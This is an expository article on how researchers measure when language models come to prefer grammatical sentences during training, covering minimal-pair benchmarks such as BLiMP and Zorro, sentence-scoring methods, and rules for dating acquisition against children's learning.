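# When Language Models Begin to Prefer Grammatical Sentences, and How the Order Compares with Children's

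## Minimal pairs, checkpoints and learning curves

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. After "The cats", it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a well-trained English model gives "annoy" a higher probability than "annoys". Developers train the model to predict words in a large body of text, without teaching it that verbs agree with their subjects. The preference for the grammatical form develops along the way, sooner for some structures than for others. Researchers track this development by saving copies of the model during training and testing each copy on the same sentences.

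Researchers ask when a language model begins to prefer grammatical sentences, in what order it learns different structures, and what the timing reveals about how it learns. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) took the idea of studying this order from research on children, who often acquire the structures of their language in a similar order and make similar mistakes along the way. This regularity gives linguists evidence about how speakers represent grammar that they cannot get from adult speech alone. The same reasoning can apply to models, provided that different models learn similarly enough that the order is not just an accident of one training run.

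### Training a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) gives the example of "preposterous", which splits into "prepo", "ster" and "ous". A causal (or autoregressive) model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. A masked model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Multiplying its predictions doesn't give the probability of a sentence, so researchers need other ways to score sentences with it.

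GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is causal, while BERT and RoBERTa, from the same period, are masked. The distinction matters when reading older studies. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It found that 59% of the studies looked only at masked models and 28% only at causal ones, although causal models have dominated in recent years.

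At each training step, the model makes predictions on one batch of text, and an algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the right tokens more probable. Batch sizes vary enormously. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of causal models on 2,097,152 tokens per step. In *BabyBERTa*, Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021) trained a small masked model of that name on transcribed speech to children, using 16 sentences per step, or about 120 tokens at their average length. After 1,000 steps, the models in the two studies had therefore been trained on very different amounts of text, so tokens are a safer unit than steps for comparing them.

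An epoch is one full pass through the training text. The standard Pythia models train for less than one epoch, stopping after about 300 billion tokens of a 334-billion-token corpus called the Pile, so more training mostly means new text. BabyBERTa goes through its 5 million words ten times, with a different random selection of words hidden each time, so its later training is mostly repetition.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters. Runs that differ only in their seeds repeat the same experiment. Without such repeats, researchers cannot tell whether a model learned one grammatical structure before another by chance.

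### Minimal pairs, BLiMP and Zorro

English speakers can tell that "The cats annoys Tim" is wrong, and linguists rely heavily on such acceptability judgements as evidence about grammar. A language model provides only probabilities, and a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar, such as being long, containing rare words or describing something odd. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect that makes one grammatical and the other not. Differences in length and vocabulary then largely cancel out. The model is correct on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher score, for example if "The cats annoy Tim" scores higher than "The cats annoys Tim". In this literature, "preference" means only that higher score. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model is correct, and guessing would give 50%.

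The usual source of pairs is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*), which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built for English. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 29 of the 42 studies that used a benchmark used this one. It has 67 paradigms, each with 1,000 pairs that test a single contrast, grouped into 12 phenomena. Argument structure has nine paradigms, while ellipsis, irregular forms and anaphor agreement (such as "themselves" matching "many girls") have two each, so an overall BLiMP score gives more weight to phenomena with more paradigms.

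A program generated all the pairs by filling linguists' templates with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. Some of the sentences are strange ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair are equally strange. To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had twenty people choose the better sentence in five pairs from every paradigm. The majority choice matched the label 96.4% of the time, and individual choices matched it 88.6% of the time. For one type of island, a structure explained below, individual choices matched the label only 61% of the time. A model that levels off at 85% may therefore match people on one paradigm and fall well short of them on another.

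*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's template-generated sentences for their limited structural variety and implausible meanings. A thousand pairs from one template provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests, and a model might pass them all using a cue that would fail in ordinary text.

Many of BLiMP's names and verbs never occur in speech to children, so a low score from a model like BabyBERTa could come from unfamiliar words as easily as from missing grammar. Huebner and colleagues therefore made a counterpart, Zorro, with 23 paradigms in 13 phenomena and 2,000 pairs per paradigm. They used only words that appear whole in BabyBERTa's small vocabulary, and they balanced the word lists so that each list occurs about equally often in child-directed speech, in news articles for children and in Wikipedia. Zorro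 covers eleven of BLiMP's twelve phenomena and adds two, including pronoun case ("they" versus "them").

Zorro is easier than BLiMP. Its designers chose simpler templates and left out BLiMP paradigms on which earlier models had done poorly. They did not collect human judgements because they assumed agreement would be close to BLiMP's. After training on child-directed speech, BabyBERTa reached 78.0% on Zorro and 61.6% on BLiMP with the same scoring method. Accuracy on one test is therefore no guide to accuracy on the other, and a date of acquisition based on a fixed level of accuracy may not carry over between tests either.

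### The structures

The table gives one pair for each of the structures that matter most in research on the order of learning. The relative-clause pair comes from Zorro, and the others come from BLiMP.

| Structure | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. |
| Subject-verb agreement, no attractor | The sisters bake. | The sisters bakes. |
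| Subject-verb agreement with an attractor | The sisters of Cheryl bake. | The sisters of Cheryl bakes. |
| Transitivity | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. |
| Reflexive binding | Mark imagines Erin might admire herself. | Mark imagines Erin might admire himself. |
| Negative polarity items | Only Bill would ever complain. | Even Bill would ever complain. |
| Wh-questions | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. |
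| Relative clauses (agreement across one) | The pages that I like were dirty. | The page that I like were dirty. |
| Islands | Who has Colleen aggravated before kissing Judy? | Who has Colleen aggravated Judy before kissing? |

An attractor is a noun near the verb that is not its subject and may differ from the subject in number. "Cheryl" is singular and stands beside the verb, so a model that matched verbs to the nearest noun would pick "bakes". Transitivity is whether a verb takes an object, which a learner has to find out more or less verb by verb. The same verb can also vary, as "boast" normally takes no object but does take one in "the spa boasts ten pools".

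Reflexive binding concerns words such as "himself", which must refer to something close by in the structure of the sentence. In the pair above, the reflexive must refer to Erin, not Mark. The pair tests this only if the model links the name Erin with women, so a late preference here may reflect slow learning of names as well as syntax.

Negative polarity items are words such as "ever" and "any", which need a licensing expression like "not" or "only" in the right position.

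In the wh-question pair, "what" is interpreted in the empty position, or gap, after "find". Linguists call this link a filler-gap dependency. Other BLiMP paradigms reverse the contrast. "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad" is grammatical, but replacing "that" with "who" makes it ungrammatical because the clause has no gap. A model biased towards "that" would do well on these pairs and badly on pairs like the first without having learned anything about gaps. Warstadt and colleagues therefore advise drawing conclusions about a grammatical concept only from several paradigms together.

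Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. In the faulty sentence of the table's last pair, "who" stands for the person kissed and has been moved out of the phrase that begins with "before". BLiMP does not treat relative clauses as a separate phenomenon, but they appear in pairs that test something else, often between a subject and its verb.

### Learning curves and the supply of checkpoints

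A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Plotting preference accuracy at successive checkpoints against the amount of training gives a learning curve. Choshen and colleagues combine the curves for all of BLiMP using a performance vector pv(L_t), which lists the accuracy acc(L_t, p) of model L at time t on each of the 67 paradigms p. The path of this vector over time is the model's learning trajectory. They measure t in steps or by perplexity, a measure of prediction error that falls as a model improves. Perplexity lets them compare two models at points where both predict text equally well, even if one took far longer to get there. This requires both models to use the same vocabulary.

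Some published curves plot performance against the size of the training corpus instead of progress through training. Warstadt and colleagues retrained two networks, an LSTM (an older design that reads text word by word) and Transformer-XL, on samples of Wikipedia that ranged from 125,000 to 64 million tokens. Each point on their curves is a model that finished training on a small corpus, rather than a checkpoint saved partway through training on a large one. These curves show how much text a model needs to learn a structure, but not when the preference arises within a single run.

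Public language models used to come with few checkpoints. When Biderman and colleagues compared model families in 2023, they counted one checkpoint per model for GPT-2, two for Meta's OPT, eight for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo. Pythia has 154 per model, taken before training, at each doubling from step 1 to step 512, and at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. The original release has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each version, every size processes the same text in the same order, so a researcher can look up exactly what a model had processed by a given checkpoint.

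The shared order also makes it easy to compare models of different sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed Pythia models of several sizes through their checkpoints on a few simple tasks and found that an ability tends to develop after about the same number of tokens regardless of model size. For repeating experiments, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) points to nine further training runs per model, each from a different seed. That study tested all 154 checkpoints for a later 14-million-parameter model, but only 20 for the larger ones.

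The doubling schedule matters because so much happens early. An English-speaking child has heard at most 10 to 50 million words by about age six, according to Huebner and colleagues. Pythia passes 50 million tokens at step 24, with six checkpoints up to then, counting the untrained model. The model's own output shows hardly anything at that stage. In *Large Language Models and Children Have Different Learning Trajectories in Determiner Acquisition*, La Fiandra, Fernandez Echeverri and colleagues had the 70-million-parameter model continue sentences from a parent's speech. Step 128 was the earliest checkpoint that consistently produced language, and even there it mostly looped phrases such as "and the". Minimal pairs can be used to test even earlier checkpoints, because every checkpoint assigns probabilities to both sentences, even if it cannot yet produce a sentence itself.

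Pythia has no checkpoints between step 512 and step 1,000, a gap of about a billion tokens. After that, its checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. Two other collections are widely used. In the Mistral runs, researchers at Stanford retrained GPT-2 from several seeds (the French company Mistral was not involved). OLMo 2 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Each collection has its own checkpoint schedule, and the spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a preference.

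Chang and Bergen cite two early studies of masked models, Liu and colleagues (2021) and Zhang and colleagues (2021), which found that most syntactic learning happens in roughly the first fifth of training. A fifth of a Pythia run is 28,600 steps, or about 60 billion tokens, which is too wide a window to show much about the order in which structures were learned.

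## How a model's preference between two sentences is scored

Researchers compute the score of a sentence in several ways, and two common ways can pick different winners from the same minimal pair.

### From token probabilities to a margin

The probability that a causal model gives a sentence, the product of its token probabilities, is tiny even for ordinary sentences. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that is easier to handle:

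log P(s) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here s is a sentence of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, and the bar means "given". Probabilities are at most 1, so their logarithms are at most 0, and more probable sentences have totals closer to 0. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, give a two-word example from a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters. "San" has a log probability of -7.749, or about one chance in 2,300, and "Francisco" after "San" has a log probability of -0.944, or 39%, for a total of -8.693.

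A causal model can predict a sentence's first word only if something comes before it. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, therefore put a start-of-text marker before each sentence for GPT-2 and leave the marker out of the sentence's total score.

The margin of a minimal pair is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one:

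margin = log P(grammatical) - log P(ungrammatical)

The model is correct on the pair if the margin is above 0. Preference accuracy is the share of correct pairs, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10. A large gap between the two sentences' scores, in either direction, does not always mean that the model is right. Of the four models that Warstadt and colleagues tested on BLiMP, only GPT-2 became more accurate fairly steadily as the gap grew.

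### Masked models

For masked models, whose predictions do not multiply into a sentence probability, the usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). Researchers hide one token, record the log-probability the model gives it, put it back, and repeat this for every position:

PLL(s) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens of s)

A PLL can differ greatly from a causal model's score. Salazar and colleagues computed the PLL of "San Francisco" with the large version of RoBERTa. "San" scored -0.006, because "Francisco" was visible, and "Francisco" scored -1.000. The total of -1.006 measures how well the words fit each other, while GPT-2's -8.693 also reflects how unlikely San Francisco was to be mentioned at all. Margins from the two kinds of model are therefore on different scales, and only their accuracies are easy to compare.

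Salazar and colleagues found that the smaller BERT model scored 84.2% on BLiMP and GPT-2 scored 82.6%. RoBERTa scored around ten points higher than GPT-2 on islands and negative polarity items, which they attribute to its use of context on both sides of a word. That explanation is plausible, but RoBERTa also trained on four times as much text as GPT-2.

Kauf and Ivanova found that the method scores words too high when they are split into several tokens. BERT's vocabulary has no entry for "souvenir", so the word becomes "so", "uven" and "ir". When only one of these tokens is hidden, the other two make it easy to predict, and a rare word gets a very high score. In one set of simple sentences, longer sentences even tended to score better than shorter ones. Their correction hides the target token and any later tokens of the same word. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy on BLiMP from 85.4% to 86.7%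 for the smaller model and from 86.5% to 87.5% for the larger one. Hiding the whole word lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger. These differences are small, but a point or two can shift an acquisition time if the learning curve is nearly flat where it meets the criterion.

### Sums and averages

Some researchers divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, which is called length normalization. This can reverse a preference, as in the invented scores below.

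| Sentence (invented scores) | Tokens | Sum | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 6 | -24.0 | -4.0 |
| Ungrammatical | 7 | -25.2 | -3.6 |

The grammatical sentence scores 1.2 higher by the sum, which makes it about 3.3 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, but 0.4 lower by the average. Suppose six of the ungrammatical sentence's seven tokens also total -24.0 and the seventh is an easily predicted word scoring -1.2. Adding that word lowers the sum, as any extra token does, but raises the average because the word is more predictable than the rest of the sentence.

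The two rules can disagree only when the sentences have different numbers of tokens. Both sentences in a BLiMP pair use the same number of entries from BLiMP's own word list, where "visit" and "drop by" are one entry each. Their token counts can still differ, because those depend on how each model's tokenizer splits words.

Warstadt and colleagues compare sums. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) call the sum the implicit standard for minimal pairs. But *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large collection of tests, scores the same BLiMP pairs by log-probability per token. So do Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, who followed a model of Meta's OPT design through training on 100 million words. They report perplexity:

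perplexity(s) = exp(-log P(s) / n)

The sentence with the lower perplexity is the one with the higher average, so this is the average rule in another form.

Manna and colleagues use a second measure to decide whether a paradigm's sentences have separated in the right direction. They add up the perplexities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, then compare the logarithms of the two totals. Unlike accuracy, this measure takes the size of the perplexities into account. However, a few sentences with very high perplexities can dominate a total, so a paradigm can count as wrong even when the model is correct on most of its pairs.

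### Scoring only the critical word

Another approach is to score only the word at which the sentence becomes ungrammatical. "The cat eats mice" and "The cat eat mice" both begin with "The cat", and the model is correct if it gives "eats" a higher probability than "eat" as the next word. Warstadt and colleagues call this the one-prefix method. The two-prefix method keeps the scored word the same and varies what comes before it. The model is correct if "eats" is more probable after "The cat" than after "The cats".

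The full-sentence score also includes everything after the critical word. For "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous", the shared beginning cancels and the margin has two parts:

margin = [log P(are | The cats) - log P(is | The cats)] + [log P(numerous | The cats are) - log P(numerous | The cats is)]

Only the first part measures whether the model predicts the right verb after "The cats". If "numerous" is generally much more likely after "are" than after "is", the second part can make the total positive even when the first is negative.

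Warstadt and colleagues compared full-sentence scoring with the prefix methods on the BLiMP paradigms that allow both, and found broadly similar results on average. But Transformer-XL did much worse with full sentences on binding, determiner-noun agreement and subject-verb agreement, which suggests that the words at the end often reversed a correct preference. GPT-2 did better with full sentences on binding. The prefix methods test a single prediction more cleanly, but they work only if the critical word determines whether the sentence is grammatical and no earlier word does. BLiMP uses full sentences because many of its paradigms don't meet that condition.

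### Word frequency, tokenization and odd sentences

Two sentences that differ in one word also differ in meaning and in how common their words are, and these differences affect the probability a model gives each sentence. Hu and colleagues show this with GPT-2, which gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". English texts mention one moon far more often than several, and this outweighs the agreement error.

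BLiMP reduces such differences but does not remove them. Manna and colleagues point out that in some argument-structure paradigms, the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences use different verbs. In the paradigm on dropped objects, many grammatical sentences have "buy" or "investigate", and many ungrammatical ones have "listen to" or "talk to". Because prepositions such as "to" are very common, they may raise the score of the ungrammatical sentence.

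One correction for frequency is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. It subtracts each token's log-probability in isolation, log P(wₜ), which reflects only how common the token is, and then averages:

SLOR(s) = (1/n) Σₜ [log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) - log P(wₜ)]

A rare word then lowers the score only if it is less likely in its context than it is in general. But corrections can also make scores vary more between similar sentences. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* used a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it to score sets of eight sentences with the same structure but different words. Ideally, the scores within a set would be similar. They varied by 0.331 standard deviations with log-probability and by 0.599 with SLOR, compared with 0.288 for human ratings.

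Tokenization also affects the score. GPT-2's tokenizer splits about a quarter of the words in the Brown corpus, a standard sample of American English, while BERT's splits 8%. In a causal model, the probabilities of the pieces multiply to give the probability of the word, so a split has little effect on the summed log probability, but it changes the token count used to compute the average. Models that process only whole words cannot tell apart the words missing from their vocabulary. The LSTM that Warstadt and colleagues tested did 5.2 points worse on agreement with irregular nouns than with regular ones. They attribute this to missing words such as "theses" and "alumni" rather than to the irregular plurals themselves.

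BLiMP's implausible sentences may also distort the scores. Both sentences in a pair are equally odd, but subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of that oddness only if it contributes equally to both. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* objects that implausibility may interact with the structure being tested, and cites evidence that odd meanings can affect people's judgements of form even when they choose between two sentences. Zorro has the same problem, with sentences like "the lie on the foot is flat". Nobody has shown that this changes the order in which models appear to learn structures.

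### Judging one sentence or comparing two

Leivada, Günther and Dentella asked several models in words whether single sentences were grammatical, and the models did little better than chance. Jennifer Hu and four colleagues repeated the study with minimal pairs and reported near-perfect performance. In *Reply to Hu et al.* (2024), the first team objects that minimal pairs hold models to a lower standard than people, who can tell that "The cats annoys Tim" is wrong without seeing the correct version.

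Leivada and colleagues answer that a sentence either breaks a rule of grammar or doesn't, so it should be possible to judge it without comparing it to a second sentence. If probability indicated grammaticality, some cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They searched for the best cutoff in the other team's data, and it classified only 60% of single sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for another. Prompting the models for a judgement had given 59% and 56%.

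Hu and colleagues (2025) explain why a cutoff fails. In their analysis, the probability of a sentence depends on its message, m, and on whether the speaker puts the message into words grammatically (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all messages and both values of g

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording and that errors are rare, with probability ε. Most of a grammatical sentence's probability then comes from its own message, so log P(s) ≈ log P(m). An ungrammatical sentence s′ that is one error away has

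log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

where A depends on the number of possible errors and on how probable the messages one error away from s′ are, compared with m. Subtracting the second score from the first gives

margin ≈ -log ε - log A

The probability of the message cancels, which is the reason for using a minimal pair. Because ε is small, -log ε is positive, and the margin is positive too unless A is large. A is large for "The moon emerge" because that string is also one error away from "The moon emerges", whose message is far more common than that of "The moons emerge".

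When two sentences are unrelated, the probabilities of their messages also affect the comparison, so a common message with an error can be more probable than a rare message without one. Length is also a problem for any cutoff on the sum, because grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, and so infinitely many of them are less probable than a given short ungrammatical sentence. This would be true even of a model with perfect knowledge of English.

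Hu and colleagues tested their predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

- Within minimal pairs, the log-probabilities of the two sentences rose and fell together, as they should if both depend on the same message.
- Larger margins went with larger differences in people's acceptability ratings, in both languages.
- When they mixed all the English sentences together, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one was at most 75%, whichever of five scoring rules they used. The models were correct on about 80% of the matched pairs.

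The average and SLOR separated the mixed sentences best, so a score for a single sentence does carry some information about its grammar.

This analysis answers the argument from the cutoff, because a model could know the grammar perfectly and still fail that test. It doesn't show that a model has anything like a person's ability to judge one sentence alone. Probability may be the wrong measure of that ability, and *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) looks inside models for a signal of grammaticality that is separate from probability. The analysis also assumes that the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate. This assumption is reasonable for GPT-2 or Llama 3, the models in the English tests, but not for a checkpoint from the first few hundred training steps, where a positive margin may have little to do with grammar.

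The complaint about double standards is weaker for BLiMP, whose human scores come from people choosing between the same two sentences. The choice of human score still matters. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) use people's individual accuracy as their standard but suggest that the majority score, which is higher, may be more accurate.

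Asking a model "Is this sentence grammatical?" tests more than its grammar, because the model must also understand the question and know how to answer it. Hu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical", which could know just as much about sentence structure and still fail. Researchers can also disagree about how to score the answers. Leivada and colleagues criticise Hu and colleagues for accepting "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer because it ended in the letter C, which stood for "correct". Research on learning cannot rely on such questions, because an early checkpoint that can only repeat "and the" cannot answer them.

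### From a preference to knowledge of a rule

High accuracy on a paradigm shows that the model's probabilities follow the contrast in sentences built from that template. A model that had learned the rule speakers use would score well, but so might one that relied on a simpler pattern. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* demonstrates this by testing hand-written rules that use only word order and the presence of particular words. One rule solves Zorro's island paradigm by choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the". Another solves a paradigm on quantifiers by looking for "more" or "fewer". With one simple rule per paradigm, the researchers reached 93.97% accuracy on Zorro and 84.35% on BLiMP.

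These scores show how predictable the templates are, but they don't show that models use such shortcuts. The researchers wrote the rules knowing the right answers, whereas a model learns from text without marked errors. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, better indicates what a learner could pick up from short sequences. Warstadt and colleagues trained one on 3.1 billion tokens of news, and it reached only about 61% on BLiMP.

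Warstadt and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-2 could match people on agreement without some general concept of number, but they don't consider BLiMP enough to prove that it has one. They suggest testing models on invented words, whose correct forms a model cannot have memorised. Success there, and on paradigms where a given shortcut leads to opposite answers, would be much stronger evidence that a model has learned a rule.

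Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because a model may follow the rule while another difference between the sentences outweighs it. This can affect the order in which a model appears to learn rules. Suppose word frequency favours the ungrammatical sentences of one paradigm by 2 units of log-probability and the grammatical sentences of another by the same amount. A model that learns both rules at the same rate will pass 50% on the first paradigm only once the rule contributes more than 2 units, but it will be above 50% on the second as soon as it has learned which words are common.

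## How a learning curve is turned into a date of acquisition

A learning curve rarely has a single point where the model has clearly learned a structure. Accuracy climbs over several checkpoints, sometimes dips, and levels off at a different height for each paradigm. To say that a model learned one structure before another, researchers need a rule that picks one point on each curve. Different rules can put the same two curves in opposite orders, as the invented scores below show.

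| Training step | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on paradigm A | 50% | 62% | 74% | 84% | 92% |
| Accuracy on paradigm B | 50% | 58% | 61% | 62% | 62% |

The model is never less accurate on A than on B. Even so, some common rules give B the earlier date.

### A fixed threshold

The simplest rule takes the first checkpoint at which accuracy reaches a chosen level, τ:

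t(τ) = min{t : acc(t) ≥ τ}

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained small models of Meta's Llama design for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They set τ at 80% because it is well above chance but still within reach in such a short run. At 80%, the model learns A at step 800 and never learns B. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, used 55% when they compared GPT-2 models with children. At 55%, A and B are both learned at step 200.

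The order of acquisition can depend on the threshold in real data too. Muckatira and colleagues list the acquisition dates for one run of their 60-million-parameter model at five thresholds. Four of their five paradigms are shown here, scored only on pairs whose key phrase (such as "this sketch") did not occur in the training text.

| Paradigm | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
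| Determiner-noun agreement | 500 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 600 | 600 | 600 | 700 | 1,300 |
| Irregular past participles | 500 | 600 | 800 | 1,400 | not reached |
| "There" with raising verbs | 800 | 1,100 | 1,400 | not reached | not reached |

Determiner-noun agreement comes before subject-verb agreement at the 70% threshold and after it at every higher threshold. The order also depends on the seed. At 80%, irregular participles come before determiner-noun agreement in this run (step 800 versus step 1,000), but after it when we take the medians of three runs (step 1,000 versus step 700).

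A high threshold also leaves many curves without a date. Muckatira and colleagues excluded 27 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms because accuracy never reached 80% in their 2,000 steps. The date also doesn't reflect changes in accuracy after the first crossing. On one paradigm about quantifiers, accuracy peaked at 93.5% but averaged 64.0% over the last few checkpoints. Requiring accuracy to stay above the threshold would avoid dating a preference that the model soon loses.

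### How much accuracy beats chance

A lower threshold dates more paradigms, but if it is too low, a model can pass by luck. Suppose a model guesses on n independent pairs. Its expected accuracy is 50%, and the standard error, which measures how far the result typically strays from that, follows from the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for right-or-wrong scores:

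standard error = √(p(1 - p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, this is 1.58 percentage points. A guessing model lands more than 1.645 standard errors above 50% only about 5% of the time, so the least accuracy that beats chance at the usual 5% level is

50 + 1.645 × 1.58 ≈ 52.6%

That is enough for a single test, but across 67 paradigms a guessing model would pass about three by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk by the number of tests, which leaves 0.075% for each. The cutoff then rises to 3.18 standard errors above 50%, or about 55%. Testing every paradigm at all 154 Pythia checkpoints would require 10,318 tests and raise the cutoff to about 57%. The 57% cutoff is stricter than necessary because neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same choices.

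All of these figures depend on the assumption that the pairs are independent, but pairs built from one template are not. Many pairs also share words. The determiner-noun paradigms, for example, rely on a handful of words such as "this" and "these". If an early checkpoint assigns too high a probability to "these", it may get most of the pairs with that word right, or most of them wrong. Warstadt and colleagues assumed that 1,000 pairs would be enough to limit random noise, but related pairs leave more noise than independent ones.

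*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish for the size of this effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m - 1)

Here m is the number of items in each group of related items, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. As an invented example, suppose a paradigm's 1,000 pairs form 100 groups of ten that share a key word, with a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so the 1,000 pairs provide only as much information as about 270 independent ones. The cutoff for one test rises from 52.6% to 55.0%, and for 67 tests from 55% to 59.7%. On a real reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

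A threshold of 55% is therefore reasonable for independent pairs but may be too low for BLiMP's. Beating chance is also a weak standard. Paradigm B, which levels off at 62%, would pass even the stricter cutoff of 59.7%, although the model still gets 38% of the pairs wrong.

### A share of the final accuracy

A threshold that depends on each curve's own final height can date curves that level off low. Evanson and colleagues used such a rule to rank the tests that their models learned. They trained 48 GPT-2 models from different seeds and tested them every 100 steps. They smoothed each curve with a moving average over six checkpoints, then took the first point at 90% of the final accuracy:

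t = min{t : smoothed acc(t) ≥ 0.9 × final acc}

Without smoothing, the cutoff for A is 90% of 92, or 82.8%, which the model reaches at step 800. The cutoff for B is 90% of 62, or 55.8%, which it reaches at step 200. B now comes first, although the model is less accurate on B from step 200 onwards. The rule measures how soon a curve gets close to its own ceiling, so a structure can count as acquired early because the model improves little on it.

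The rule also sets the cutoff at 90% of final accuracy measured from zero, although guessing already gives 50%. If a curve ends at 55%, the cutoff is 49.5%, and a model at chance meets it before learning anything. The same problem affects any curve that ends below about 55.6%. Evanson and colleagues ranked only tests with a final accuracy above 50%, which still allows curves that end between 50% and 55.6%. They acknowledge that noise can make a test with low final accuracy seem learned early, and suggest that this is why their rule surprisingly placed agreement in simple sentences among the last tests learned and a long-distance wh-question among the first.

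Measuring from chance fixes part of the problem:

cutoff = 50 + 0.9 × (final acc - 50)

The cutoffs become 87.8% for A and 60.8% for B, which moves the dates to step 1,600 and step 400. If a model finishes above 50%, a score of 50% is no longer enough to pass, but B still comes first. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) describes a similar rule for words, which sets the cutoff at a fixed percentage of the way from a starting value to an endpoint. It also describes a rule that dates a word to the point where its curve settles close to its neighbouring values.

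Any rule based on final accuracy also depends on when training stops. If the run in the example had ended at step 400, A's final accuracy would have been 74% and its cutoff 66.6%, so its date of acquisition would have been step 400 instead of step 800, even though the first 400 steps were the same.

Smoothing also delays the measured date of acquisition. Averaging the current checkpoint with the five before it gives a score centered two and a half checkpoints earlier. With tests every 100 steps, a steadily rising curve would get its date about 250 steps late. This delay is harmless when comparing curves that rise steadily, but it can obscure the order in which structures are learned in the first few hundred steps.

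### The midpoint of a fitted curve

Another rule comes from research on children's first words. Braginsky and colleagues (2016) fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the proportion of children who produce a word at each age, and took the age at which the curve reaches 50%. Chang and Bergen (2022), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, adapted this method to four models. For accuracy on minimal pairs, a logistic curve has the form

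acc(x) = low + (high - low) / (1 + e^(-k(x - m)))

where x is usually the logarithm of the training step, k sets the steepness, and low and high are the levels at the two ends. At x = m the exponential equals 1, so accuracy is exactly halfway between low and high, and m is the date.

Chang and Bergen applied the idea to surprisal, -log₂ P(word), which falls as a model gets better at predicting a word. For each of 611 words, they averaged surprisal over up to 512 occurrences at about 200 checkpoints in a run of one million steps. Their cutoff was halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word. Because the curve is fitted to all the checkpoints, one odd result has little influence on the date.

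In the example, the halfway point between 50% and the final accuracy is 71% for A and 56% for B. The model first reaches these levels at step 400 for A and step 200 for B, so this rule also puts B first. The results of all the rules so far are below.

| Rule | Date of A | Date of B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% accuracy | 200 | 200 | Tie |
| 80% accuracy | 800 | Never | A first |
| 90% of final accuracy | 800 | 200 | B first |
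| 90% of the way from 50% to final accuracy | 1,600 | 400 | B first |
| Halfway from 50% to final accuracy | 400 | 200 | B first |

For children, the 50% point is the age at which half of them produce the word, and each child may have started using it quite suddenly, whereas for a model it is the point at which a single learner is halfway through its improvement. A closer equivalent to the children's measure would be the step at which half of a set of training runs with different seeds have met some criterion.

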